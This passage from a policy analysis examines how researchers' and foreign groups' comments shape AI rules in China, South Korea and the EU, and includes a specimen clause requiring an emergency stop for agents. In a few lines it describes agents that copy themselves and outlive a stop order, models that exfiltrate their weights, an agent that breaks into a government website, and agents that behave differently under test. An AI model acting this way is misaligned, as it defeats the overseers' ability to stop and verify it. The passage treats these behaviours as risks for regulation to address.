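The result runs from 0 (no shared words) to 1 (the same vocabulary). Suppose a draft tells providers to "report serious incidents within seven days" and the final text changes "seven" to "fifteen". The two phrases share five of the seven different words they contain, so *J* is about 0.71, even though companies now have more than twice as long to report. In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) had the same problem with American environmental rules. When they checked their software's labels by hand, they found that text similarity was a poor guide to whether an agency had changed a duty or only tidied its wording.

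Matching words can also mislead when both texts draw on the same source. In *Recommendations on Updated Draft Enforcement Decree to the AI Basic Act* (2025), BSA, a software trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, suggested that South Korea add a line to its draft rules on labelling AI-generated content, saying that labels should be effective, interoperable and reliable as far as technically possible. If that phrase had appeared in the Korean rules, a text comparison would have suggested that BSA was the source. But BSA had adapted the phrase from Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, and Korean officials could have taken it from there too.

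It is also hard to trace a number in a law to a particular paper. South Korea's safety duties start at 10^26 operations of training compute, a figure that Markus Anderljung and his co-authors discussed in their 2023 paper on frontier models. President Biden's executive order also used that figure, so the match doesn't show that South Korean officials had read the paper.

Process tracing checks each link between a submission and a clause:

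1. The outsider sent the idea before the drafters settled the wording.
2. It reached the office responsible for the text.
3. Somebody who could edit the text read it.
4. The new wording first appeared after that.
5. The wording survived later rounds of changes.

Dates can disprove a claim that a submission changed the text, but they rarely prove one. The claim fails if the ministry had already written the clause when the submission arrived, and otherwise it remains only possible. Political scientists call this a hoop test, because a claim has to get through the hoop to remain possible. A "smoking gun", such as an internal draft in which an official has pasted the outsider's sentence and noted where it came from, is much stronger evidence, but outsiders seldom see one.

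The available evidence usually can't show whether input changed the text, and China's generative AI measures are an example. A group of Chinese scholars published five suggestions on 24 April 2023, less than two weeks after the draft came out. Brussee (2026), in *Public Consultation and Policy Change in China’s Cyber Governance*, reports that experts also sent their critical articles to the CAC, and that the final text took the softer approach they wanted. Whether their input caused the change is unknown, since the CAC doesn't publish the comments it receives or explain what it did with them.

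Interviews with drafters can fill that gap. The origin of the delivery-worker clause is so well documented because Sheehan talked to advisers to the CAC. But drafters forget, and some will give a foreign visitor too much credit or be reluctant to admit that an idea came from abroad. An interviewer gets better evidence by asking where a clause came from before naming a possible source, and then separately asking someone else who was involved. Even an honest drafter may not know that a local colleague's proposal began as a foreign paper.

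It is hardest to tell whether the clause would have appeared anyway. Fan and Yao's data give some idea of how often rules change without much prompting. American officials revised 69.0 per cent of the duties that at least five commenters had addressed, but they also revised 51.5 per cent of the rest. If the two groups of duties were otherwise alike, about three-quarters of the revisions in the first group would have happened without the extra attention. They probably weren't alike, so this is only a rough guide, but it gives commenters reason to be cautious about claiming credit.

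Before sending a submission, a researcher can write down and date a prediction of what the final text will probably contain without it. This makes it easier to tell later whether the submission changed the text. The prediction is still weak evidence, but it is better than trying to remember a year later what seemed likely.

### Whether comments change rules

The United States has the best data because its agencies publish most comments and must consider them. Courts can overturn a rule if the agency ignored the record. Fan and Yao studied 70,075 comments on 36 rulemakings by the Environmental Protection Agency between 2010 and 2022. Their software extracted 12,243 separate duties from 29 of the proposed rules and matched comments to the duties they discussed.

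The gap of 17.5 percentage points between heavily commented duties and the rest shrank when duties were compared within a single rulemaking, and the remaining difference could have been chance (an odds ratio of 1.54, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.83 to 2.87). The larger gap may arise because controversial rules both attract more comments and need more revision. Most of the revised duties had drawn no comments. Opposition did not seem to matter more than support, since officials revised 62.3 per cent of the duties that someone opposed and 68.3 per cent of those that someone supported.

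*DOCKET* (2026) looks for borrowed language instead. A language model classified 1,000 pairs, each matching a comment to an American agency with a provision on the same subject. In 13.8 per cent of pairs, the final rule used specific phrasing from the comment that was not in the proposal. In another 15.8 per cent, the agency addressed the concern in its own words, and in 35.4 per cent it rejected the suggestion. These figures overstate an ordinary comment's chances of influencing a rule, because the sample included only provisions that the agency had changed or added.

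An agency's reply to a comment is not good evidence that the comment changed the rule. Fan and Yao cite Love's study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no matching change in the rule. They also cite earlier work by Yackee and Yackee, who found that only business commenters influenced final rules.

Brussee compared the draft and final versions of 25 documents that China's CAC drafted between 2014 and 2023, and sorted them by how firm the agency's own preferences were likely to be. The median Jaccard similarity between draft and final text was 0.53 where he judged those preferences weak, as on consumer privacy, and 0.78 where he judged them strong, as on censorship and critical infrastructure. He put AI in the middle group because controlling it can conflict with China's wish to lead in it.

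Rules that more agencies signed also tended to change more, but the correlation with similarity was modest (−0.25 by one measure and −0.38 by another). Because there were so few documents, the correlation became much stronger when Brussee left out one set of cybersecurity rules, which 13 agencies had issued almost unchanged. Rules on new technologies or on subjects likely to cause public controversy did not change more than other rules.

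Brussee concludes that comments matter most when they help the CAC with something it already wants, or when agencies disagree among themselves. He cautions that officials may keep negotiating in private while the public consultation is open, so comparing the draft with the final text can't show whether the comments or the negotiations caused a change. His study also doesn't cover the closed meetings to which the CAC invites selected experts, which may have more effect than public comments.

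Other Chinese agencies may listen more. Kornreich (2019), in *Authoritarian responsiveness*, examined a random 2 per cent of the 27,899 online comments on a draft health reform. Comments affected the revised draft even after he controlled for media coverage and the ministries' preferences, and the government responded most to the people who would carry out the reform. Balla, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Notice the comment?*, collected draft policies, comments and official responses on a much larger scale. Brussee cites their work as evidence that central bodies, which issue the national AI rules, are less responsive than others.

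European research on AI has mostly studied what people asked for. *AI Regulation in the European Union* (2023) studies the preferences of companies, non-profits and others, using the 1,216 contributions to the Commission's 2020 consultation on its plans for the AI Act. It does not measure whether the law moved towards any of those preferences. Heike Klüver's *Lobbying in the European Union* (2013) measured this kind of influence on other subjects by comparing interest groups' positions with 56 Commission proposals. She found that the combined strength of everyone on the same side mattered more than the strength of any one group. This suggests that a safety institute would have more influence if it found allies before commenting.

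### What happens after an incident

The American political scientist John Kingdon set out the best-known theory of political timing in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He described three "streams" that mostly run separately. In the first, officials notice problems, often because of a disaster or a worrying statistic. In the second, specialists develop proposals, sometimes for years before anyone in power is interested. The third is politics, including elections, new ministers and changes in public mood. A policy window opens when a problem or a political change gives officials a reason to act and somebody attaches a proposal to it. It closes when officials feel they have dealt with the matter or another crisis takes its place.

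A timing window is the period in which drafters can still change a particular point in a rule. It may open only after public interest has faded. It differs from Kingdon's policy window, which concerns whether officials take up a subject at all.

If Kingdon's account is right, officials responding to a public incident will turn to existing proposals, prefer those that seem to address the incident, and lose interest fairly soon. Australia is a recent example. According to ZDNet Korea's *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로* (2026), OpenAI told the Australian government in September 2026 that an AI agent had broken into a government website. By mid-November the government had announced plans to require independent assessments and incident reports from developers of the most advanced AI, and to create a new regulator. It had complained that it received too little information about the break-in, a problem that compulsory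 reporting directly addresses. The EU, California and New York already had similar duties in law, so Australian officials did not have to devise one from scratch.

All this fits the theory, but so would many other outcomes, because people usually identify a policy window after a proposal has gone through it. The theory is also little help in predicting how long officials will take. The CAC published its draft on generative AI 132 days after the release of ChatGPT, but its full draft on deepfakes came almost three years after the face-swap video that caused the alarm. Australia has yet to decide which developers its duties will cover and when those duties will begin, so an expert who had nothing ready in September can still help with those decisions.

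### A worked example of early and late input

Input sent while officials are still drafting a rule can affect its scope, but the sender may not know who the drafters are. Comments on a published draft go to an official address, where someone will probably log them, but successful comments at that stage usually change only the wording.

The chance of changing the final text is the product of three chances:

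chance of being read × chance of adoption if read × chance of surviving later stages

The following numbers are invented to show how the trade-off works:

- Drafting stage: 0.2 × 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.015
- Comment stage: 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.0081

An early paper has a 1.5 per cent chance of success here, compared with about 0.8 per cent for a late comment. Four out of five early papers never reach a drafter, but they still do better overall because a drafter who reads one is much freer to use it.

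The order reverses if the chance of being read at the drafting stage falls below about 0.11, since 0.108 × 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.0081. A researcher whose Chinese colleague will hand the paper to a drafter probably has a better chance than that. A researcher who posts a paper in English and hopes a drafter finds it probably has a lower chance, and would do better to wait for the comment draft. The order also reverses if the early idea's chance of surviving later stages drops from 0.5 to below 0.27, as it might when several ministries still have to agree.

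Doing both gives a chance of about 2.3 per cent, if success at one stage doesn't affect success at the other. If the early work takes 100 hours and the comment takes 20, the comment has a better chance of success per hour, but a change of scope may be worth far more than a change of wording.

None of the studies can supply real values for this calculation. The 13.8 per cent in *DOCKET*, for instance, can't replace the invented 0.01, because the sample excludes every provision that agencies left unchanged.

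### Chinese and European cases

The cases in the table are among the better-documented changes to Chinese and European AI rules.

| Case | When the point was decided | What happened | Evidence about the source | Does it favour coming early? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery workers, China, 2021 | Before the comment draft | The CAC included a duty to protect them | Advisers credited a magazine article and the outcry | Yes |
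| Algorithm registry, China, 2021 | During drafting | The CAC created a registry | An expert had presented New York's, but China had its own precedents | Yes, weakly |
| Generative AI measures, China, 2023 | After comments | Research exempted, accuracy duty softened | Domestic critics had asked for softer rules | No |
| TC260-003, China, 2024 | After comments | Sentence on deception and self-replication added | None | No |
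| GB/T 45654, China, 2025 | Before the comment draft | That sentence left out, and not restored | None | Yes |
| General-purpose AI, EU, 2021 | Early in the Council's work | Subject added, on terms that suited developers | A non-profit had raised it three months earlier | Partly |
| Tiered duties, EU, 2023 | Final negotiations | Extra duties for the most capable models | A non-profit had published a similar plan a month before Spain's proposal | No |
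| External evaluation, EU code, 2025 | Third draft | Outside testing became the default | The chairs controlled the text | No |

Half of these cases contradict the advice to send input early. However, the sample is biased toward late influence, because researchers can only compare published drafts. If an outsider persuades a drafter to add a clause before the first draft is published, the comparison shows no change, and the influence usually becomes known only if someone discloses it.

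The late changes also had causes that a foreign commenter would struggle to reproduce. The chairs of the EU code could write the clause themselves, and Spain was running the Council's side of the negotiations. In the generative AI case, Chinese companies and scholars could tell the CAC that its draft would hold back an industry the government wanted. The sentence added to TC260-003 is the most encouraging change for safety researchers because it shows that drafters can add safety content after a consultation, but its source is unknown.

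A rule can also change after it has taken effect. Brussee writes that China's 2022 measures on data exports required so many security assessments that the CAC's local offices could hardly cope. The agency reversed much of the system in 2024. Officials may be more receptive to evidence that a requirement doesn't work once it is in force than at the comment stage, when they still hope it will work.

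### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea publishes more of the process than China does. Legislators first introduced an AI bill in July 2020, and the National Assembly merged 19 bills into the AI Basic Act of December 2024 (OECD, 2026). The Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It left much of the detail to an enforcement decree, which the science ministry still had to write (Lee, 2026, *South Korea's AI Basic Act*). A ministry notice, which ranks below the decree, contains the finer rules on safety.

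The ministry presented a draft decree on 8 September 2025 and planned to collect reactions that month, before the formal consultation, according to Asia Business Daily. The formal comment period ran for 40 days, from 12 November to 22 December. Two days after it closed, the ministry announced that it would finalise the decree without major changes, as Yoo (2025) reported for MLex. It rejected calls to suspend the Act's duties. Anyone who saved their main argument for the formal consultation probably submitted it too late to change the decree much.

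Earlier input did not work much better for the American groups that tried it. The trade association CCIA (2025) criticised the September draft on transparency and on how it defined high-impact systems. ITIF, a Washington think tank, asked legislators in *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025) to drop the revenue and user thresholds that oblige some foreign companies to appoint a Korean representative. BSA filed comments in October, and in December it was still objecting to the revenue threshold and repeating several of its earlier requests.

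The ministry did change the text between September and November. The September draft let companies label AI-generated content in a form that either people or machines could read. The November draft added that a company using a machine-readable label must also tell users at least once, in words or sound, that AI had made the content. BSA asked the ministry to restore the September wording. The draft was therefore open to change that autumn, but others seem to have influenced it more than BSA did.

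Dates can rule out a claim that input changed the text. Companies wanted more time, and the ministry promised a period without fines, but that idea predates the comments of November and December. In September, Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion* had already reported a guidance period before fines.

One part of the promise may still have been a response to late comments. In December BSA warned that officials could investigate companies even while they weren't issuing fines. The following month the government said it wouldn't carry out fact-finding investigations for at least a year either, according to The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. The timing is consistent with BSA's influence, but Korean companies had the same interest in avoiding investigations. In a December survey that Lee cites, 98 per cent of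 101 local AI start-ups did not feel ready for the law. Comparing the decree's drafts might not reveal this concession, since a ministry can promise not to investigate without changing the text.

The safety duties in Article 32 also changed late. The draft decree applied them to systems trained with at least 10^26 operations. A separate draft notice added two conditions, that the system use the most advanced technology and that it pose a risk of broad and serious harm to life, safety or basic rights. By August 2026 the decree itself included all three conditions. BSA had asked the ministry to rely less on compute and more on risk, but the ministry had already written the two added conditions into its notice. Someone comparing only the drafts of the decree might therefore wrongly credit BSA with the change.

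Their new position matters because the ministry can amend its own notice, whereas the cabinet has to approve a decree. The conditions are also so narrow that the safety duties cover very little. In January the government believed that no existing model, Korean or foreign, met the criteria. Critics had called the definition too narrow during the consultation, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash over limited scope* (2025).

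The draft rules on incident reports became stricter after the Act and the decree were both in force. An earlier draft notice, summarised by the law firm Baker Botts, gave companies seven days to report a serious incident. BSA's *Comments on Draft Notice to Implement Article 32 of AI Basic Act* (2026) shows that a new draft in August 2026 gave them 24 hours to make a first report, seven days to describe their initial response and 15 days to report the outcome. Kingdon's theory would suggest the July attack on Hugging Face as a possible cause. Establishing that would take evidence that the ministry chose the 24-hour limit after the attack and with it in mind.

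A safety researcher who stopped following the decree once it took effect would have missed this draft, but BSA commented on it. BSA asked the ministry to wait, to lengthen the deadline and to limit reports to severe and specific harms. It also argued that vague definitions could lead companies to report trivial errors or to look for fewer risks. The possibility that companies would look for fewer risks should worry safety researchers too, and they could have suggested clearer definitions while supporting the short deadline.

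The ministry had meanwhile set up a working group in March 2026 to review the Act, because some earlier comments needed wider agreement or further changes to the law. Comments that came too late for the decree can therefore still inform this review. The group's members come from universities, industry associations and civil society, and include BSA, a foreign trade group that failed to get the duties suspended.

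Some reopenings are of little use for safety. South Korea's July 2026 revision of the decree dealt with public procurement, access to AI and support for start-ups (MLex, *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act*, 2026). The bills now before the National Assembly are more promising. Members introduced nine between 22 June and 3 August (안, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, 2026). One would let the state designate and manage models that threaten national security or public safety. Another would make companies set limits on an AI agent's permissions in advance. Its sponsors introduced it on 25 June, about two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, so the attack can't have prompted it.

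BSA expects the working group to consider whether training compute should still determine when the safety duties apply, and whether those duties should cover models or the systems built on them. The answers will affect which developers Article 32 covers. An outside researcher with evidence on either question could send it to a member of the group now. The minimum one-year grace period ends in January 2027, unless the government extends it.

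## Writing a proposal that a foreign drafter can use

A submission that arrives in time can still fail because the drafter can't turn it into a clause. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025), which proposes that China should require frontier safety policies, shows how much an outside author has to supply. It was presented at a workshop of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The paper was partly outside input and partly domestic, because four of its six authors were at Chinese universities and two British research programmes supported two of the six, including one at Tsinghua.

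Under the proposal, a company would announce which dangerous abilities it will test for, what level of each would trigger action, and which precautions it would then take. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, the 2026 revision of the paper, is firmer. It suggests that regulators could refuse to register a model unless the company had such a policy and the model had passed tests for dangerous abilities.

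The argument has five steps:

1. In April 2025 Xi Jinping called on China to "establish systems for technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response" for AI.
2. The national emergency plan of February 2025 had already mentioned AI.
3. The Emergency Response Law divides emergency work into four phases: prevention and preparedness, monitoring and warning, response and rescue, and recovery. Frontier safety policies would provide methods for the first two.
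4. Regulators already make companies assess and register generative AI services before offering them to the public.
5. Regulators could therefore add a frontier safety policy to the documents a company must keep, and dangerous-capability tests to the assessment.

### From Xi's speech to a duty on companies

The quotation in the first step is accurate, and China Daily (2025) has the same English wording. But it comes from one of six paragraphs on Xi's speech in Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), and most of the others are about research, chips, industry and skilled workers.

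*Forum* (Webster, Loke and others) collects short comments from specialists, who disagreed about Xi's speech. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment called it Xi's most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns and expected regulation soon. Helen Toner of CSET was struck by how closely it followed earlier party messages, with no mention of large language models or more advanced systems. Two contributors from Concordia AI pointed out that Xi had not specified any risks. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, suggested that his wording resembled documents that CnAISDA, China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes, had circulated in Paris that February.

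The first step is stronger now than when the paper was written. In July 2026 Xi repeated the call for monitoring, warning and emergency response, and said China must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from MIRI, an American research institute. An updated proposal should quote this speech, because it names one of the dangers that the tests would look for.

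The second step is weaker than it looks. Zhang and colleagues write that the National Emergency Response Plan lists AI incidents next to earthquakes and epidemics as potential emergencies, and infer that the authorities are seriously considering AI catastrophes. The plan mentions AI safety once, in a list of subjects that officials should monitor. That list includes earthquakes and epidemics, but also plant pests, traffic conditions and the movement of people. The plan's separate list of emergencies doesn't name AI, although it does name cybersecurity and data security incidents. The plan therefore shows that officials want to watch for AI problems, but not how bad they expect those problems to be.

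Other parts of the plan would help the proposal more. The plan makes the CAC responsible for coordinating responses to cybersecurity, data and information security emergencies, so a drafter can see which agency might take charge of an escaped model. It also tells officials to raise the response level decisively for unlikely but very dangerous events. Although that instruction applies once an emergency has begun, it shows that Chinese emergency planning already allows for such events.

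The law in the third step has a similar limit. Article 2 of the Emergency Response Law, as revised in 2024, covers natural disasters, accidents, public health incidents and social security incidents. It does not mention AI, so an AI failure falls under the law only if it fits one of these classes. A better legal basis may be the State Council's 2024 measures on emergency plans, which the 2025 paper doesn't cite. They define an emergency plan as one that a government body, company or other organisation prepares in advance to reduce the damage from an emergency. A frontier safety policy is much like this, but the definition doesn't oblige an AI developer to write such a plan.

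The largest gap is between these official aims and the specific duty. Officials could answer Xi's call with a telephone line for reporting incidents, or with more monitoring of online content. They could also decide that TC260's September 2025 emergency guide is enough, although Concordia AI says it does not explicitly address frontier risks. To close the gap, the proposal would have to show that these simpler measures miss a danger the government has said it wants to prevent. Xi's 2026 remark on loss of control makes this easier to show, because an incident hotline does little good if nobody can stop the system.

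The paper also cites a precedent, TC260's February 2024 warning about self-replication and weapons. It calls the document containing the warning a draft, but that document was the final version of TC260-003, and the drafters of the later national standard left the warning out. The people who worked on both documents would probably notice the mistake. They might also ask why the committee should restore a warning it had already dropped. A good answer would be to offer the test that the original warning lacked.

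Practice in other countries supports the proposal only moderately. The 2025 version argued that Chinese companies would be meeting the standards of competitors such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The 2026 version removed that passage, and its references include a report that Anthropic had dropped its main safety pledge. A Chinese company could reasonably ask why the law should hold it to a commitment that an American rival had loosened for itself. The EU's AI Act and California's law are better examples because companies can't exempt themselves from a statute.

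No Chinese official appears to have responded publicly to either version, and no Chinese scholar besides the authors appears to have published a reply. This is weak evidence about the proposal's quality, because the authors wrote in English for technical conferences and Chinese agencies rarely say which papers they have read.

### Whether content regulators could test for dangerous capabilities

China's national standard for generative AI shows that regulators are willing to set numerical thresholds and make companies meet them. Zhang and colleagues argue that these thresholds also show a willingness to set "capability-based safety standards", but the standard's tests check a model's answers, whereas a dangerous-capability test measures what the model can do.

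A model can pass a content test by refusing to answer, but it may still contain the knowledge, and users of an open model can often remove the refusals with further training. A dangerous-capability test must therefore get the best performance out of the model, which the company may not want to do. Regulators can also check content rules themselves by typing a forbidden question into a public chatbot, but they can't as easily check whether a company made a serious attempt to bring out a model's ability to help with a virus.

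Some tests would be easier to add than others. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk framework recommends WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench, two sets of biology questions. Officials who already require companies to maintain question banks could require these within months, although they test a model's knowledge rather than its practical ability to help someone build a weapon. The paper also discusses tasks in which an agent takes many steps, and uplift studies, which compare how well people do with and without the model. These need specialists, secure computers and, for some biological work, laboratories.

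CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, wrote in January 2026 that AI was harder to test than traditional network and data security, and that existing management methods did not fit it well. CAICT was arguing for a new framework, so it had a reason to stress the difficulty, but it also advises the officials who would have to run the tests. Content regulators plausibly have enough leverage over companies to enforce dangerous-capability tests, since they could withhold registration for a missing test as easily as for a failed one. It is much less certain that they could tell a good test from a poor one, so a proposal should specify who would check the results.

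### Seven things a drafter needs

A comment is most useful when the drafter can copy it into the text and defend it to colleagues. The table lists the parts of such a comment and compares them with what the paper provides.

| Part | What the drafter needs | What Zhang and colleagues provide |
|---|---|---|
| Clause number | The exact place to change | Two stages of the assessment in GB/T 45654, without clause numbers |
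| Present wording | The official text, in its original language | None |
| Proposed wording | A sentence to paste in | A description of what the policy should contain |
| Reason | A problem that the present wording leaves unsolved | The standard deals mainly with content |
| Evidence | Tests, incidents or experience with similar rules | Chinese policy documents, foreign laws and existing tests |
| Cost of compliance | Who must act, and how much work it takes | None |
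| Legal basis | The power that allows the agency to impose the duty | The generative AI measures, or a future AI law |

A conference paper meant to put an idea on the agenda doesn't need all seven parts. But someone has to write the missing parts before a committee can use the proposal, and an overworked drafter may not do it.

The comparison chart in *Emergency Response Law (Revision)* (Wei, 2024) is a good model for presenting proposed wording. It puts two drafts and the final law side by side, so a reader can see at once that the second draft added "in accordance with the Constitution" to Article 1. A commenter can lay out the present and proposed wording in the same way, unless the committee supplies its own form.

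A proposal should give a reason that officials can repeat. When China's government presented its revision of the emergency law to the legislature in December 2021, its explanation began with instructions from Xi and the premier. It then listed six problems with the old law, such as incomplete systems for reporting information. A foreign commenter can let Chinese officials cite their leaders' instructions, but should describe a problem specific enough to go on such a list.

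Commenters often overlook the burden their proposal would impose, although it may decide whether drafters accept the proposal. In 2025 the "AI Plus" policy of China's State Council set a target of more than 70 per cent uptake for agents and smart devices by 2027, and more than 90 per cent by 2030. Drafters of an agent standard can't easily accept a duty that would slow down every shopping assistant. A duty limited to agents able to do serious damage would be easier to reconcile with the target.

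### An invented comment on an agent standard

In the sample comment below, the clause number, current and proposed wording, and cost figures are invented because the drafters of China's mandatory agent standard have not published a text. The documents cited under "evidence" and "legal basis" are real.

| Part | Specimen entry |
|---|---|
| Clause number | 6.3, Stopping an agent |
| Present wording | "Providers shall take effective measures to prevent agents from going out of control." |
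| Proposed wording | "The provider of an agent that can run code or change its own permissions shall enable an authorised person to stop it. Within 60 seconds of a stop instruction, the provider's system shall block new tool calls, revoke the agent's credentials and stop every copy the agent has started. The provider shall demonstrate this in 300 consecutive trials before release, and shall keep a log of the agent's actions for six months." |
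| Reason | A laboratory can't test "effective measures", and an agent's copies may keep running after someone has stopped the original. |
| Evidence | The national computer emergency centre's alert on the OpenClaw agent (March 2026); the Shanghai AI Laboratory's experiments on agents that copy themselves |
| Cost of compliance | About 15 working days to build the test and one day to repeat it. Agents that can't run code or change their permissions are exempt. |
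| Legal basis | Article 10 of the Standardization Law, on mandatory standards for safety; the May 2026 guidelines on agents, which ask developers to get better at blocking improper behaviour |

The alert is useful evidence because the emergency centre that issued it is also helping to draft the standard. The 2026 version of the paper lists the alert with two other Chinese warnings about OpenClaw, one from the industry ministry's vulnerability database and one from the industry alliance behind China's voluntary safety commitments. A real comment should quote the passage describing the relevant fault, since a general warning about OpenClaw doesn't show that anyone had trouble stopping it.

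A drafter may also ask why the comment requires 300 trials. Suppose an agent fails to stop with probability *p* each time. Its chance of passing *n* trials in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance at 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that the trials can't rule out with 95 per cent confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

With 20 trials, *p* is about 14 per cent, which is far too high for an emergency stop. With 300, it is about 1 per cent. The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use, so it would be falsely reassuring for an agent that behaves differently when it detects a test.

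### *Anquan* and other translation problems

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security. English-speaking researchers usually use "safety" for preventing harm from an AI system and "security" for protecting the system from attackers. The same word appears in the Chinese terms for food safety, cybersecurity and national security.

Translators don't always make the same choice between "safety" and "security". Graham Webster, who edited the *Forum* collection, notes that his site translated Xi's phrase about AI in 2018 as "secure, reliable, and controllable", although "safe" is also possible. The official English name of TC260's voluntary framework uses "Safety", as Lin (2025) gives it in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*. The 2026 paper's reference list gives the title of TC260-003 once with "Safety" and once with "Security", so an English reader could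 easily mistake one document for two.

The same ambiguity can change what a proposal asks for. A foreign researcher who requests "stronger AI safety assessments" may be thinking of models that copy themselves. A drafter who reads the request in Chinese could reasonably take it as a call for better protection against hackers, stricter censorship or fewer foreign chips. Concordia AI reported that a Politburo session in February 2025 placed AI risks under "public security", together with disaster prevention, food and drug safety, and cybersecurity. The Chinese terms for all of these except disaster prevention contain *anquan*, and officials in each field have their own idea of what an assessment should include.

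The best remedy is to describe the event the rule should prevent, such as "the model copies its parameters to a server that the provider does not control". This is hard to misread in English or Chinese, and it avoids relying on *shikong* (失控, "loss of control"), which is ambiguous in official texts too.

"Controllable" is also easy to misread. In the 2025 speech, Xi said he wanted AI itself to be controllable, but he also wanted China's chips and basic software to be *zizhu kekong* (自主可控). The English version of the Xinhua report translates this as "autonomously controllable", which sounds like a description of a machine that controls itself. Webster explains that the phrase means free of problematic foreign dependencies. It refers to a policy of import substitution, so it wouldn't support a commenter's case for an emergency stop.

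In Chinese standards, *ying* (应) marks a requirement and *yi* (宜) a recommendation, so translating "shall" with the wrong one can turn a requirement into a recommendation. A Chinese engineer who has worked on standards should check the wording, even if a professional translated it.

Descriptions of Chinese rules also need care. The 2025 paper said that the national standard makes developers test answers to "politically sensitive questions". The 2026 version refers to "content security requirements", which is closer to how Chinese regulators describe their own work. The 2026 version doesn't explain the change, but a drafter could circulate the second phrase among colleagues less awkwardly.

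### When officials adopt the aim in another form

Linking a proposal to a government's stated aims gives officials a reason to consider it, but it also lets them decide what serves those aims. The 2025 paper's appendix suggests that companies monitor users' questions for signs of misuse, to catch people building weapons or malware. It cites an Anthropic system as evidence that companies can do this while protecting privacy. If the CAC turned this into a rule, it could add political speech to the list of suspicious questions, leave out the privacy protection, and still describe the result as early warning.

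The frontier safety policy itself could become mere paperwork. The proposal is open to letting companies set their own thresholds, as California does. A company could then choose thresholds that no model is likely to reach for years, file the policy with its registration and change nothing else. The proposal acknowledges that self-regulation can lead to secrecy and underreporting. It would be more likely to avoid these problems if it stated that the threshold, the test and the precaution depend on each other, and supplied wording that kept all three in one clause.

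Authors can also prepare a weaker version that they would still support, and they should know before sending the comment which changes would make them oppose it. In the specimen comment, the clause would still be worth having if the drafters cut the number of trials but kept the duty to revoke an agent's credentials. A version that kept the six-month log but removed the stop requirement would be one to oppose, because it would make companies store a detailed record of what people did with their agents without making the agents any easier to shut down.

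## What funders can pay for, and the laws that restrict them

Writing a comment like the specimen on stopping an agent requires reading the Chinese draft, running the trials and estimating what compliance would cost. Foreign foundations can pay for most of this work, but they can't buy a seat on TC260 or a vote in the Council of the EU. In China, they generally can't make a grant until a local partner has filed the details with the police.

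### What money buys at each stage

Before officials take up a subject, funders mostly pay for research and training. Coefficient Giving, an American foundation called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is one of the largest funders of AI safety. Its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, typically offered $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years. Applicants could work in any country, though charities outside the United States might face extra checks. As Open Philanthropy, it also recommended £845,790 for ARENA, a programme that trains engineers for technical work on alignment. Grants like this can take years to affect a rule. Someone who learns to test models in 2026 may be advising a standards committee in 2030, or may be working for an AI company instead.

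Meetings can be expensive. Good Ventures' *FAR.AI* records a grant of $6.65 million over two years to FAR.AI, a research non-profit, for events and other programmes that bring together people in AI safety. The best-documented funding connected with China is smaller. Longterm Wiki's *Safe AI Forum*, which copies the funder's description, lists two Open Philanthropy grants totalling $1,167,513 to the organisation that runs the IDAIS scientists' dialogues. The stated purpose is "its work on AI policy", so the entry doesn't show how much of the money went on meetings with Chinese scientists.

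During drafting, funders can pay for an expert's time. If an expert costs an employer €80,000 a year, five hours a week on a standards committee costs about €10,000 a year, plus travel. Even the smaller European grants could cover this. The European AI & Society Fund's *New grantees start work to put social justice at the heart* announced grants of up to €60,000 for work on implementing the AI Act, including its technical standards. The fund chose the recipients from 61 applicants. Its aim was to protect fundamental rights, so this money was not for work on weapons or loss of control.

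Funders can also support domestic organisations for several years and let them decide when to act. The same fund's *€1.8 million to sustain 14 public interest organisations redirecting AI* describes funding that averages about €129,000 per organisation. The fund's *Grantee Database* lists €105,000 over two years for the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German group that brings civil rights cases and will work on AI transparency and the accountability of large technology companies.

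At the comment stage, translation is probably the best value. A professional translator could have translated the draft of GB/T 45654 into English in a week or two for a few thousand dollars, well before comments closed. Testing tools cost far more but stay useful after the deadline. Open Philanthropy's *SeedAI* records $1,610,178 in general support for an American non-profit whose work includes policy on testing AI. A funder could also pay for a public test of whether AI agents copy themselves, which Chinese drafters could use without dealing with the funder.

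None of these grants paid a Chinese organisation to work on a Chinese rule. Foreign money can reach Chinese researchers, as the British support for the proposal on frontier safety policies shows. A private foundation that wants to do the same first has to consider the Overseas NGO Law.

### China's Overseas NGO Law

According to NPC Observer's *Law of the People's Republic of China on Managing the Activities*, the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, drafted China's law on overseas NGOs, and the legislature's Standing Committee passed it in April 2016 by 147 votes to 1, with one abstention. It took effect in January 2017. ChinaFile's bilingual text, *Law of the People's Republic of China on Administration of Activities*, defines overseas NGOs as foundations, social groups, think tanks and other non-profit bodies legally established abroad. This definition covers nearly every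 foreign organisation likely to fund AI safety work.

An NGO may not work in mainland China, or pay anyone there to work on its behalf, unless it has registered a representative office or filed each temporary activity through a Chinese partner.

| | Representative office | Temporary activity |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | An NGO that has been active abroad for at least two years | An NGO with a Chinese partner |
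| Approval | A government body must agree to supervise the office, and then the police decide | The partner obtains any approvals it needs and files with the police |
| Timing | The police decide within 60 days of accepting the application | The partner files at least 15 days before the start |
| Duration | No fixed limit in the law | One year, after which the partner must file again |
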